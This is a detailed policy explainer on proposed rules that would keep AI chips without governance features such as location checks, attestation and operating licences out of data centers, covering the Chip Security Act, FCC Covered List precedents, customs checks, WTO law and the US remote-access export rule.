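# Rules That Bar AI Chips Without Governance Features from Data Centers

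## What are governance features, and why check chips where they run?

An accelerator is a computer chip built to do many simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI system. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. AI companies connect thousands of these chips to train a leading model, and only a few factories can make them, so governments that want to influence advanced AI have often started by controlling the hardware. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022.

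Once a chip has left the exporter, neither the exporter nor the US Department of Commerce can reliably tell who holds it or what it is doing, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. One proposed remedy is governance features, which are functions in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software stored on it) or its package (the housing around the silicon) that let an outside party verify the chip's location, identity or use, or limit that use. iPhones already have a related feature, security hardware that blocks unapproved apps.

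A government that wants such features in AI chips could adopt a manufacturing rule, which would require chip designers, foundries (the plants that fabricate chips) and packagers to build the features in. Or it could adopt a deployment rule, which would require importers, cloud providers and data-center operators to install and run only chips that have them.

### The features

These features differ in how ready they are, though proposals often describe them as equally ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale: "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering work but no basic research), "requires R&D" (plausible, but with no working prototype) and "speculative".

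Location verification usually works by timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a reply signed with its own secret key, and the server measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Measurements from several servers can show roughly which country a chip is in. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and repeats Brass and Aarne's estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. A version that can withstand tampering by the chip's owner is further off. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave location tracking by secure hardware their lowest readiness grade.

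Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or state. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. The chip checks its firmware's signature at start-up and, on request, signs a report that a verifier compares with reference values. Nvidia's H100 can do this, and Intel runs a service that collects a GPU's signed evidence and passes it to Nvidia for checking. So far, the market for attestation has been cloud customers who want assurance that nobody is reading their data. A regulator faces a harder case, in which the owner has physical access to the chip and wants to falsify its reports. Ansari judges the gap between the two uses to be substantial but narrowing.

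Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, for checking both the identity and location of chips. It runs a small program on the host computer and streams data about the GPUs to a cloud service, and Converge Digest (2026) reported in May that it was free to data-center customers. Nvidia said on November 30, 2026 that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and let customers verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. Earlier that year, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors a chip-tracking bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom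 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Fleet Intelligence is not a hardened feature, because the operator controls the computer on which the program runs. Its attestation may also work only on the two latest generations of Nvidia chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, if Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a vendor's glossary page, is right.

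An operating licence is a signed digital permission with an expiry date. If the issuing authority doesn't renew it, the chip slows down or stops. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner could block a "stop" command from reaching the chip, but blocking messages would not prevent a licence from expiring. Intel already sells processors with features that it unlocks by licence, and one design from the research organization RAND would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Ansari classifies licences that could resist a determined owner as "requires R&D".

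Usage metering counts the operations a chip performs, so that an authority could check or cap the computing power used in a training run. The scheme CNAS describes combines metering with licensing, so the chip uses up its licence as it works. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but its designers meant them for debugging, and anyone who can access the firmware can also access them. Petrie has proposed a sturdier design that would scatter about 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about half a percent of an H100. By one estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

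The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would seal the accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor, and all data and instructions would pass through that processor. It could produce signed claims about the work done, such as that a model took less than a given amount of computation, or block work that breaks a rule. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues think some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say high physical protection could take several years. Ansari rates it "requires R&D".

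### Why a rule on makers would miss some chips

A manufacturing rule is appealing because inspectors would have few places to watch. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world made chips finer than 14 nanometers. A certified foundry or packager would have accepted inspection and built the features into its chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that inspection might involve machines that make only the approved design, tests by someone other than the maker, and close examination of perhaps one in every thousand finished devices. At that rate, examiners would have a 63% chance of picking at least one device from a doctored batch of 1,000, but less than a 10% chance for a batch of 100. Barnett and colleagues rank this kind of verification among the least ready interventions.

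Aarne and Petrie sort the threats to such a system into tampering with devices that have the mechanism and building up stocks of chips that don't. A somewhat finer division is useful here. A featureless chip, meaning an accelerator that lacks the required features in working order, can appear in five ways:

1. An uncertified plant makes it. The plant may be secret, or it may belong to a state that has openly stopped applying the rule. Aarne and Petrie concede that no technical mechanism would stop a country with its own chip industry from doing that.
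2. A certified plant makes it from a design with the feature removed or quietly broken. The culprit would have to get past the plant's overseers and then past the testers.
3. Someone diverts the chip before the feature is active. An operating licence does nothing until someone loads the keys, and an enclosure does nothing until a packager fits it. A chip that slips away before then is an ordinary accelerator.
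4. The owner disables the feature later. CNAS warns that the designers of commercial security hardware don't usually plan for a well-funded attacker who has the device in hand.
5. The chip is older than the rule. This is legacy stock, and Aarne and Petrie expect there to be a great deal of it, some of which its owners could send back for refitting.

Smugglers already divert finished chips. CNAS recounts one reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Those chips had no governance feature that still needed to be activated, but smugglers could use the same methods to get chips with one.

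Better factory inspections would make doctored designs rarer, but they would miss undeclared plants, chips that owners alter after the sale, and chips sold before the rule began. Training a large model on such chips, however, requires installing thousands of them in a building with a very large power supply, which gives a government a second chance to check them.

### What a deployment rule would do

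Under a deployment rule, a participating state (one that has adopted the rule, alone or under an agreement with others) would let operators run only chips that have the governance features. An inspector would need to establish whether the chip in the rack passes the test today, but not how a failing chip came to lack the features. Even that narrower question is hard to answer.

The state could apply the rule at the border, through cloud licences, or through facility permits. At the border, customs officers would turn away AI chips that lack governance features. A cloud licence would let a provider rent out computing power only from chips that have them. A facility permit would make permission to build, power or run a data center depend on the chips inside. None of these is enough alone. Customs officers don't see chips made inside the country, and a cloud licence doesn't cover a company that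 trains models on its own machines. A facility permit can cover both, but only at sites the authority knows about.

The idea is practicable only because there are few operators. Aarne and Petrie point out that a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of data-center AI chips, in a limited number of large facilities, and already keep records for export-control purposes. Aarne and Petrie would probably leave out consumer graphics cards, even though the best gaming cards aren't dramatically weaker than data-center chips, because one buyer collecting enough cards to matter would be conspicuous. They also accept that a census of chips would never be complete, and that nobody could prove that no government has a secret data center. The realistic aim is therefore to govern the largest concentrations of computing power, which will leave some small ones uncovered.

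A deployment rule binds the operator in the country where a chip runs, whereas an export control binds the seller. The deployment rule therefore applies equally to imported chips and those made domestically. American export controls, for example, require a licence to ship AI chips above certain performance levels if the chips contain American components or are made with American tools, and the decision depends largely on where the chips are going. On November 17, 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Commerce Department said that it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

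A deployment rule also differs from a country-of-origin rule, which would bar chips from a particular country or maker. A deployment rule would admit a rival state's chip if its governance features worked, and would bar a chip from an approved country if it lacked them. States might well adopt both rules, and a rival would have some reason to suspect that a deployment rule was really meant to keep out its chips.

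### Who has proposed such a rule, and has anyone adopted one?

The idea appears in the flexHEG literature more as an open question than as a worked-out proposal. In a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie list questions that an international body would have to settle, including which clusters of AI chips without the mechanism should face extra oversight and reporting, and which should be "prohibited altogether". They don't answer this one because it depends on the agreement's goals and on the technology of the day. But they do describe a register of data centers, random visits to look for undeclared clusters, and a cap on the size of clusters without the mechanism, which the body could lower if oversight went badly. Together, these measures make up most of a deployment rule, although they limit the quantity of chips without the mechanism rather than excluding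 them.

Petrie and colleagues focus on demand. They recommend adding tamper protection and attestation to security standards for data centers, such as FedRAMP, the program through which the US government approves cloud services for its agencies. They would also require both features in chips that governments buy for high-security work, if that didn't hamper the purchase much. These measures would get operators used to the idea that the chip itself has to meet a standard, though they wouldn't bar chips without the features from ordinary commercial data centers. Petrie and colleagues imagine governments later turning good practice into a requirement, first for sensitive uses and then, under an international agreement, for most large data centers. One obstacle is that no standard yet exists for tamper protection suited to AI chips.

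As of early December 2026, the United States had not adopted a deployment rule of this kind. The closest American measure is the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of advanced chips. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would not apply to chips that stay in American data centers.

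The bill might not require a feature in the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, in which the term also covers physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, and it could satisfy that text by having auditors check serial numbers in person. Whether the final law leads to governance features would therefore depend on what the department picks.

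Nvidia has gone further than Congress in one respect. It announced on November 30 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the firms that rent out computing power on Nvidia chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. A year earlier it had presented the software as opt-in. The requirement applies to operators, as a deployment rule would, but it is a vendor's condition of business that covers only Nvidia's products and that Nvidia can drop at will. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) noted that nobody yet knew when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen to a provider that refused.

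## How could a state stop chips without the features at its border?

Customs services already turn away toys, cars and radios that fail a national standard, and a state could do the same with AI chips that lack governance features. It would publish a list of covered goods and a technical standard, laboratories would certify the chip models that met the standard, and customs would admit only certified goods. Chips are harder to police than toys, though, because inspectors can't tell from the outside whether the features work, and because chips refused by one country are still valuable and someone else will buy them.

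### What customs would check

Accelerators cross borders as bare silicon dies bound for a packager, as finished chips, as circuit boards and inside complete servers, so the list of goods would have to include all of these. The Harmonized System, the classification that customs services use worldwide, puts integrated circuits under heading 8542, computer parts such as graphics cards under 8473 and complete computers under 8471. None of those headings depends on a chip's speed. An officer who sees only the code can't distinguish a server with eight H100s from an ordinary office server, so the importer would have to declare the accelerators separately. An importing state could borrow categories from American export rules, which use 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Dies need their own rule because a sealed enclosure is added only during packaging. Customs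 could admit dies only if they were going to a certified packager.

The state would also need a performance threshold. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The US rule of October 2023 set its main threshold at 4,800 and a lower one for chips with high performance relative to their area. A TPP threshold of 4,800 alone would also cover some gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300. The state could add a test of whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers, but makers control their own marketing. It could also exempt small consignments of gaming cards.

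Customs would ask for a certificate of conformity for each covered model, stating that an approved laboratory had tested a sample and that the sample met the standard. The certificate would have to name the firmware version as well as the model, because new firmware can switch a feature off.

A certificate for a chip model doesn't prove that the chips in a crate are genuine and unaltered. The importer would file the serial number of every accelerator before the shipment arrived, and customs would compare the numbers with a chip registry, an official list of accelerators by serial number, owner and site. Certified plants would enter each chip in the registry as it left. If a serial number were missing from the registry, the chip might have come from an uncertified plant. If the registry already listed the number at a data center abroad, someone had probably copied a label. Officers could also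 power up a few servers from the shipment and have the chips produce attestations, which are harder to fake than a label. That takes equipment and trained staff, so customs would probably do it only for a sample of shipments.

Customs would normally detain a shipment that failed, give the importer some time to correct the paperwork, and then return, confiscate or destroy the goods. Returning the chips is a poor remedy because the exporter could resell them in a country without the rule. If the chips were under American export controls, moving them to a third country could also require an American licence. It would be better to confiscate chips that can't be refitted and hold the rest in a bonded warehouse until a certified packager had refitted them. Customs could also send the serial numbers to other participating states, so that the importer couldn't bring the same chips in through another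 port.

### The Chip Security Act

The closest American measure sets conditions on exported chips rather than imported ones. Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Rules Committee posted in June. It would cover products in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, some related categories and "functionally equivalent" items, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centers. It excludes central processing units and chips that mainly route network traffic. It sets no TPP threshold of its own, so the threshold would change with the export rules.

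Under the amendment, a "chip security mechanism" could be any of these:

1. Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
2. Periodic certifications that all the chips are accounted for, made by a company with headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another body that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable. The American company or its subsidiaries would have to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
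3. Location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server, using secure software or firmware.
4. Any other method that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

The amendment calls the company certifications "attestations", but they are statements by a firm and are not signed by a chip. Only the timed signal is clearly a governance feature. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a trusted cloud provider might only have to certify its inventory, while a new reseller might have to use location checks.

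Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors came. The March version that Rehman quotes would have required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text instead requires it to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress, which would give the department considerable control over how demanding its rule was.

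Those recommendations would be due 210 days after the Act became law. The department would have to propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year, which could leave only about three months between the two. If the president signed the Act at the end of December 2026, the requirement could come as late as the end of December 2027. The department would also have to assess possible improvements within two years of the law's passage and could then take up to two more years to require them, so the first stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

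The amendment also doesn't direct the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Operating licences and flexHEG's sealed enclosure would go well beyond what it demands. The amendment would, however, allow the department to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, in effect a registry of exported chips, and to make designers, sellers and distributors supply the information.

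The Chip Security Act has advanced in Congress but has not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and sponsors then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. The House passed its own defense bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, eight days after a Senate motion to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Nvidia and its competitor AMD sought changes to the Act in September. By November, the Senate's version of the defense bill included the Act, but the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

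Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for the final package, and Eastland reported on December 4 that the bill had changed very little. Congressional leaders hadn't yet released the final text, and the package still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

The Act would exempt chips inside the United States because its purpose is to stop chips from reaching countries under an American arms embargo or others that the Secretary names. Violating it would count as violating export-control law. An accelerator shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a data center in Texas would need no security mechanism, however its owner used it there.

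### Turning an export condition into an entry condition

An importing state could use the same list of goods but would need a narrower definition of a security mechanism. Site audits and company certifications happen after delivery, so customs can't check them. A timed location check needs a running chip, and the relevant result comes from the data center where the chip ends up. At the border, officers could confirm only that the chip model supports the check and that the importer has enrolled each chip with the verification service.

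A state could connect the two stages with a customs bond, a sum that the importer deposits and loses if it breaks a condition. Customs would release the servers against the bond and return the money once every chip had responded from the declared address, perhaps within 60 days. The bond would give the importer a reason to keep the feature working at least until installation, but it would do little about later tampering.

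Much of the engineering might already exist. If the US Commerce Department chose location checks under the Chip Security Act, American chip designers would have to support them for export, and other countries could require the same function in imported chips at little extra cost. They could also ask the department to share its record of chips instead of building their own registry. A state that wanted tamper-proof hardware would have a harder time, because a chip designer might abandon a small market rather than redesign its product. Several states acting together would have more influence, though some governments would object that features designed abroad could serve as backdoors.

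An entry condition would also apply to chips that American export law doesn't control. Huizenga's text shows why that matters to American firms, since it would let the Commerce Department waive its requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and foreign chips without the features were available in sufficient volume.

### The Covered List as a precedent

The United States already keeps certain electronics out by refusing to authorize them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, must authorize nearly every product that emits radio energy, even unintentionally, before anyone can import or sell it. A 2020 law required the FCC to publish a "Covered List" of equipment that designated security bodies consider an unacceptable risk, and in 2022 the FCC stopped authorizing equipment on the list. According to the FCC's *Protecting Against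 National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), those rules covered all telecommunications and video-surveillance equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, as well as equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera for uses such as guarding government buildings. Applicants must declare that their product isn't covered and name an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers. The FCC can use a faster procedure to revoke an authorization obtained with a false declaration.

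That system resembles what an import rule for AI chips would need. But the Covered List is based on country of origin, so better security can't get a Huawei router removed from it.

The FCC's ban applied only to new authorizations, so importers could keep bringing in and selling models approved before it. In October 2025 the FCC created a procedure to end this, and on June 26, 2026 it used the procedure to stop further imports and sales of approved equipment that had joined the list in 2024 or earlier. DroneXL (2026) described this as the end of a nearly four-year window for older products from the five Chinese firms. People who already owned the equipment could keep using it, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. An import rule for AI chips would likewise let owners keep using chips already in the country unless the state also regulated use.

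The list has grown quickly since then. In December 2025 the FCC began adding whole categories of foreign-made products. It started with drones and their critical components, then added routers in March 2026 and power inverters and advanced robots on July 28. Makers can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for exemptions, but they must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. The inverter ban took effect immediately, and the FCC narrowed it within a month, according to *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper 2026).

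The extension closest to AI chips covers components. Since October 13, 2026, the FCC has refused to authorize a device that contains a "logic-bearing" part from a listed company if that company couldn't have obtained authorization for the whole device. According to Mondaq's *FCC Tightens Equipment Rules*, these parts include integrated circuits that use digital techniques and run at more than 9,000 cycles per second, a definition that AI accelerators easily meet. But a server with Huawei's AI chips might still escape the ban, because Huawei's listing concerns telecommunications and video-surveillance equipment, and the FCC might not count a server as either.

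On October 22 the FCC announced that it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Nobody has a complete list of the component makers that the rule covers, and Huawei's 2023 filing of its affiliates didn't mention HiSilicon, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), so manufacturers have to investigate their own suppliers. A registry of individual AI chips would make that easier, provided the certified plants kept it current.

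Disputes over individual products can also take a long time. In February 2025 the FCC ordered Luminys, an American subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxlink, to explain why it shouldn't lose some authorizations over suspected false statements. The agency later said that an affiliate of a listed company appeared to have made the equipment. It ended the case in Luminys's favor on January 20, 2026, after the company made another filing, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *FCC Clears Luminys Equipment, Ends National Security Review*. An eleven-month wait would be expensive for the owner of a shipment of AI servers, because newer chips soon outclass them.

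A chip rule should also allow for updates from the start, since a certificate tied to one firmware version would lapse with every patch. The FCC's rules would have barred even security patches for drones and routers approved before they were added to the list, so the agency issued waivers that now run until 2029. The chip standard could accept any update that the chip designer signs and the laboratory has checked, with an emergency route for urgent fixes.

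The FCC might be able to apply its list to AI chips directly, if one of the designated security bodies found that accelerators without governance features posed an unacceptable risk. The law concerns communications equipment, so a company could argue in court that an AI server falls outside it. Courts do examine such boundaries, as in 2024, when a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" as "unjustifiably broad". The agency didn't adopt a replacement until July 2026.

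### What a border check can't reach

An import ban would do little in a country such as China, which could fill its data centers with AI chips from its own factories. A US ban would stop more chips at first, because the foundry TSMC makes most of the leading American designs in Taiwan, but it would stop fewer as production moved to TSMC's plants in Arizona.

The state could close part of this gap by requiring a certificate for sale as well as import, as the FCC does. That still wouldn't cover a company that designed its own accelerators, had them made in the same country and never sold them. Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. A US law of 2022 will restrict federal purchases of products that contain chips from certain Chinese makers. According to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*, the rule that procurement officials proposed in February 2026 to carry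 out the law would apply to purchases of any size, wherever the seller assembled the product. Commercial data centers that don't sell to the government could ignore it.

Smuggled chips would also bypass the check, because their importers don't declare them. An operator trying to escape monitoring could hide chips on the way into a participating state much as smugglers already do on the way to China. It could declare a server under the general code for computers without mentioning the accelerators inside. The paperwork would look normal, so officers would have to open the case to find the chips. Registry checks would catch copied serial numbers, but only on goods declared as containing AI chips.

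### Would trade law allow it?

Most trading nations belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade governs mandatory product standards. A member's standards must treat imported products no less favorably than similar domestic ones and must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as national security. Members must also use suitable international standards where they exist. Where none exist, they must notify other members of significant new rules and take their comments into account.

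An import ban alone would be vulnerable to a trade complaint, because it would hold foreign chips to a standard that domestic chips didn't have to meet. A state would have a stronger case if it required the same features in domestic chips, which it would need to do anyway to close the gap in enforcement. A complaining country could still argue that audits or a registry would provide the same security with less disruption to trade. It would have an even stronger argument against exemptions that depended on moving production to the importing country, as the FCC's do.

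A rule that named particular companies would be harder to present as a product standard. In *FCC prohibits importation and marketing of previously authorised covered communications equipment*, the trade monitor Global Trade Alert classifies the FCC's June 2026 order as a firm-specific import ban and puts it in the category for licensing and quotas.

A state could also invoke the security exception in the WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Article XXI allows a member to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel held that it could decide whether such an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel found no such emergency and rejected the US defense of its steel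 and aluminum tariffs. A panel might reach the same conclusion about rivalry over AI. Lawyers also disagree about whether the exception covers breaches of the technical-barriers agreement, which has no equivalent article.

A government that lost a WTO dispute over such a ban could keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which hasn't had enough members to hear a case since December 2019. Unless both sides had agreed to another form of appeal, a state that barred chips without the features would be more likely to face retaliation from the exporting country than a binding judgment.

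## How could cloud licences be tied to the hardware behind them?

A company can use chips without importing them. It can rent time on accelerators in a foreign data center, send its data there over the internet and download the trained model, all without any goods passing through customs.

For years, Chinese companies could rent capacity outside China on the advanced AI chips that American rules stopped them from buying, as the law firm A&O Shearman explained in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips while demand in China fell, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but renting was simpler and appeared to be legal.

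A deployment rule that ignored renting would have the same gap. A company in a participating state could follow the rule on its own machines and train its largest models on rented chips abroad that lack governance features. Domestic providers could also keep renting out chips that entered the country before the import ban.

### A licence to sell accelerator time

A participating state could require a licence to sell accelerator time above some threshold, and grant licences only to providers whose rental chips are all registered and have working governance features. No state has such a licence yet.

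The state would first have to choose who holds the licence. One rental can involve a landlord who supplies the building and power, a finance company that owns the chips, a cloud provider that runs them and a reseller that finds the customer. The provider is probably the best choice, because it decides whose work runs on which chip and can remove a chip that fails a check. In an earlier scheme for approving data centers, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead told the owner of the computing hardware to apply. Ownership is easier to prove because there are invoices, but an owner that is a finance company may never see the racks.

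The provider would declare each accelerator's serial number, model, firmware version, site and owner, and the authority would compare these with the chip registry. The provider would also declare which chips it rents out. Cloud companies usually group chips into pools. When a customer orders a virtual machine with eight GPUs, for example, software picks eight from the pool, and the customer rarely knows which ones. The simplest licence condition would therefore be that the pool contain only registered chips.

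A provider could cheat by sending customers' work to chips without governance features. Billing records would sometimes expose this. A provider with 10,000 registered chips can sell at most 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if it billed for 8 million, it must have used other chips. A provider with many idle registered chips could hide the substitution more easily.

Customers could help too. At the start of a rental, the chip could send the customer an attestation, which the customer's software would check against the registry. This would protect honest customers from a dishonest provider, but a customer who wanted chips without governance features would have no reason to report them.

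Resellers often combine capacity from several clouds. The state could let them work without a full licence as long as they bought only from licensed providers and recorded which provider served each customer. It would also have to decide whether to license companies that sell a model's answers rather than machine time. It would make sense to require a licence from an AI company that answers customers' questions on its own accelerators, because it is selling the use of those chips. A small software firm that passes questions on to that company runs no accelerators and could be exempt.

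The state could require a licence from any foreign provider that sells to its residents, wherever the chips are. It could accept a licence from another participating state or issue its own, if the provider agreed to inspections. The government of the country where the chips are might refuse to let foreign inspectors in, but some host governments may collect part of the information themselves. Malaysia, for example, plans to make data centers disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

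### The American rule on remote access

The closest law in force restricts who may rent the chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS's press release (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

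The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to export AI chips, or to re-export or transfer them abroad, if the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to or for restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

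An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. Five of Nvidia's newer racks, each with 72 B200 chips, would also exceed it, according to National Law Review. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 but never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

The threshold limits how much capacity a customer can use at once, but not how long they can use it. A customer with 757 H100s, just under the limit, could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in a year at full speed. Training runs don't reach full speed, but even at 40% the total would be nearly 10²⁵, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

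Law firms describe the count slightly differently. WilmerHale writes of the access that restricted companies receive at a data center, which suggests counting all of them together. Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), advises operators to track the total for each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s from one data center, the data center would exceed the threshold if they were counted together, but not if each customer group were counted separately.

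Providers can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several sites. The count includes "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. However, a customer could rent 500 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, and the rule doesn't seem to count those chips together. Training one large model that way would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but running many smaller jobs would be easy.

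Chip suppliers must obtain records of the data center's know-your-customer checks, which establish who its customers are and who owns or controls them, and be able to give those records to BIS. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Without this presumption, a supplier could lower its legal risk by not asking who the customers are.

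The checks have to go beyond the data center's direct customers. The law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the rule can also apply when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that operators may not have a contractual right to ask about their customers' customers. Katten recommends new contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit customers, suspend their service or terminate their contracts. A hardware licence would require similar terms between providers and resellers.

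Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes an American chip that sits legally in an overseas data center and never moves, while a customer in a restricted country rents it remotely. If the data center starts to provide restricted companies with computing power above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" of the chips. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original import. Suppliers that ship without a licence must now warn recipients about this, but operators that bought their chips earlier may never have received a warning.

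Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until January 19, so operators may have to apply before they know whether it will change the rule.

BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal. Since October 2023, its regulations have required a licence to export AI chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this requirement always covered data centers where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. It has urged violators to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

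The new rule doesn't apply to data centers inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. Section 744.24 would not stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Texas.

### What would have to change to require a feature

Section 744.24 does not require chips to have governance features. An operator in Germany could disable attestation on every H100 it owned and still comply, as long as its customers were acceptable. A data center serving restricted companies above the threshold would need a licence even if every chip had all the governance features.

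BIS could add a hardware condition for some operators without changing the regulation. Because it decides applications case by case, it could grant a licence only if the chips responded to location checks or produced attestations. It has already attached remote-access conditions to chip licences. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows chips to go to China only if, among other things, the recipient checks its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. But most foreign data centers don't serve restricted companies on this scale, so they wouldn't need a licence under section 744.24 and the condition wouldn't apply to them.

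To cover the others, BIS would have to rewrite several provisions:

1. The licence requirement in paragraph (a)(1) depends on where the customer is based. BIS would need to add a second trigger, which would apply when a supplier knows that a data center will rent out chips without working features, whoever the customers are.
2. Note 3, which sets out the customer checks, would have to add serial numbers and attestation records to the information that suppliers collect. A data center that refused to provide them would then create the same presumption of knowledge.
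3. The warning to recipients in paragraph (e) would have to state that disabling a feature counts as a change of use and requires a licence.
4. The 90-day transition in paragraph (b)(3) would have to be longer for operators with older chips, since few could refit or replace thousands of accelerators in three months.

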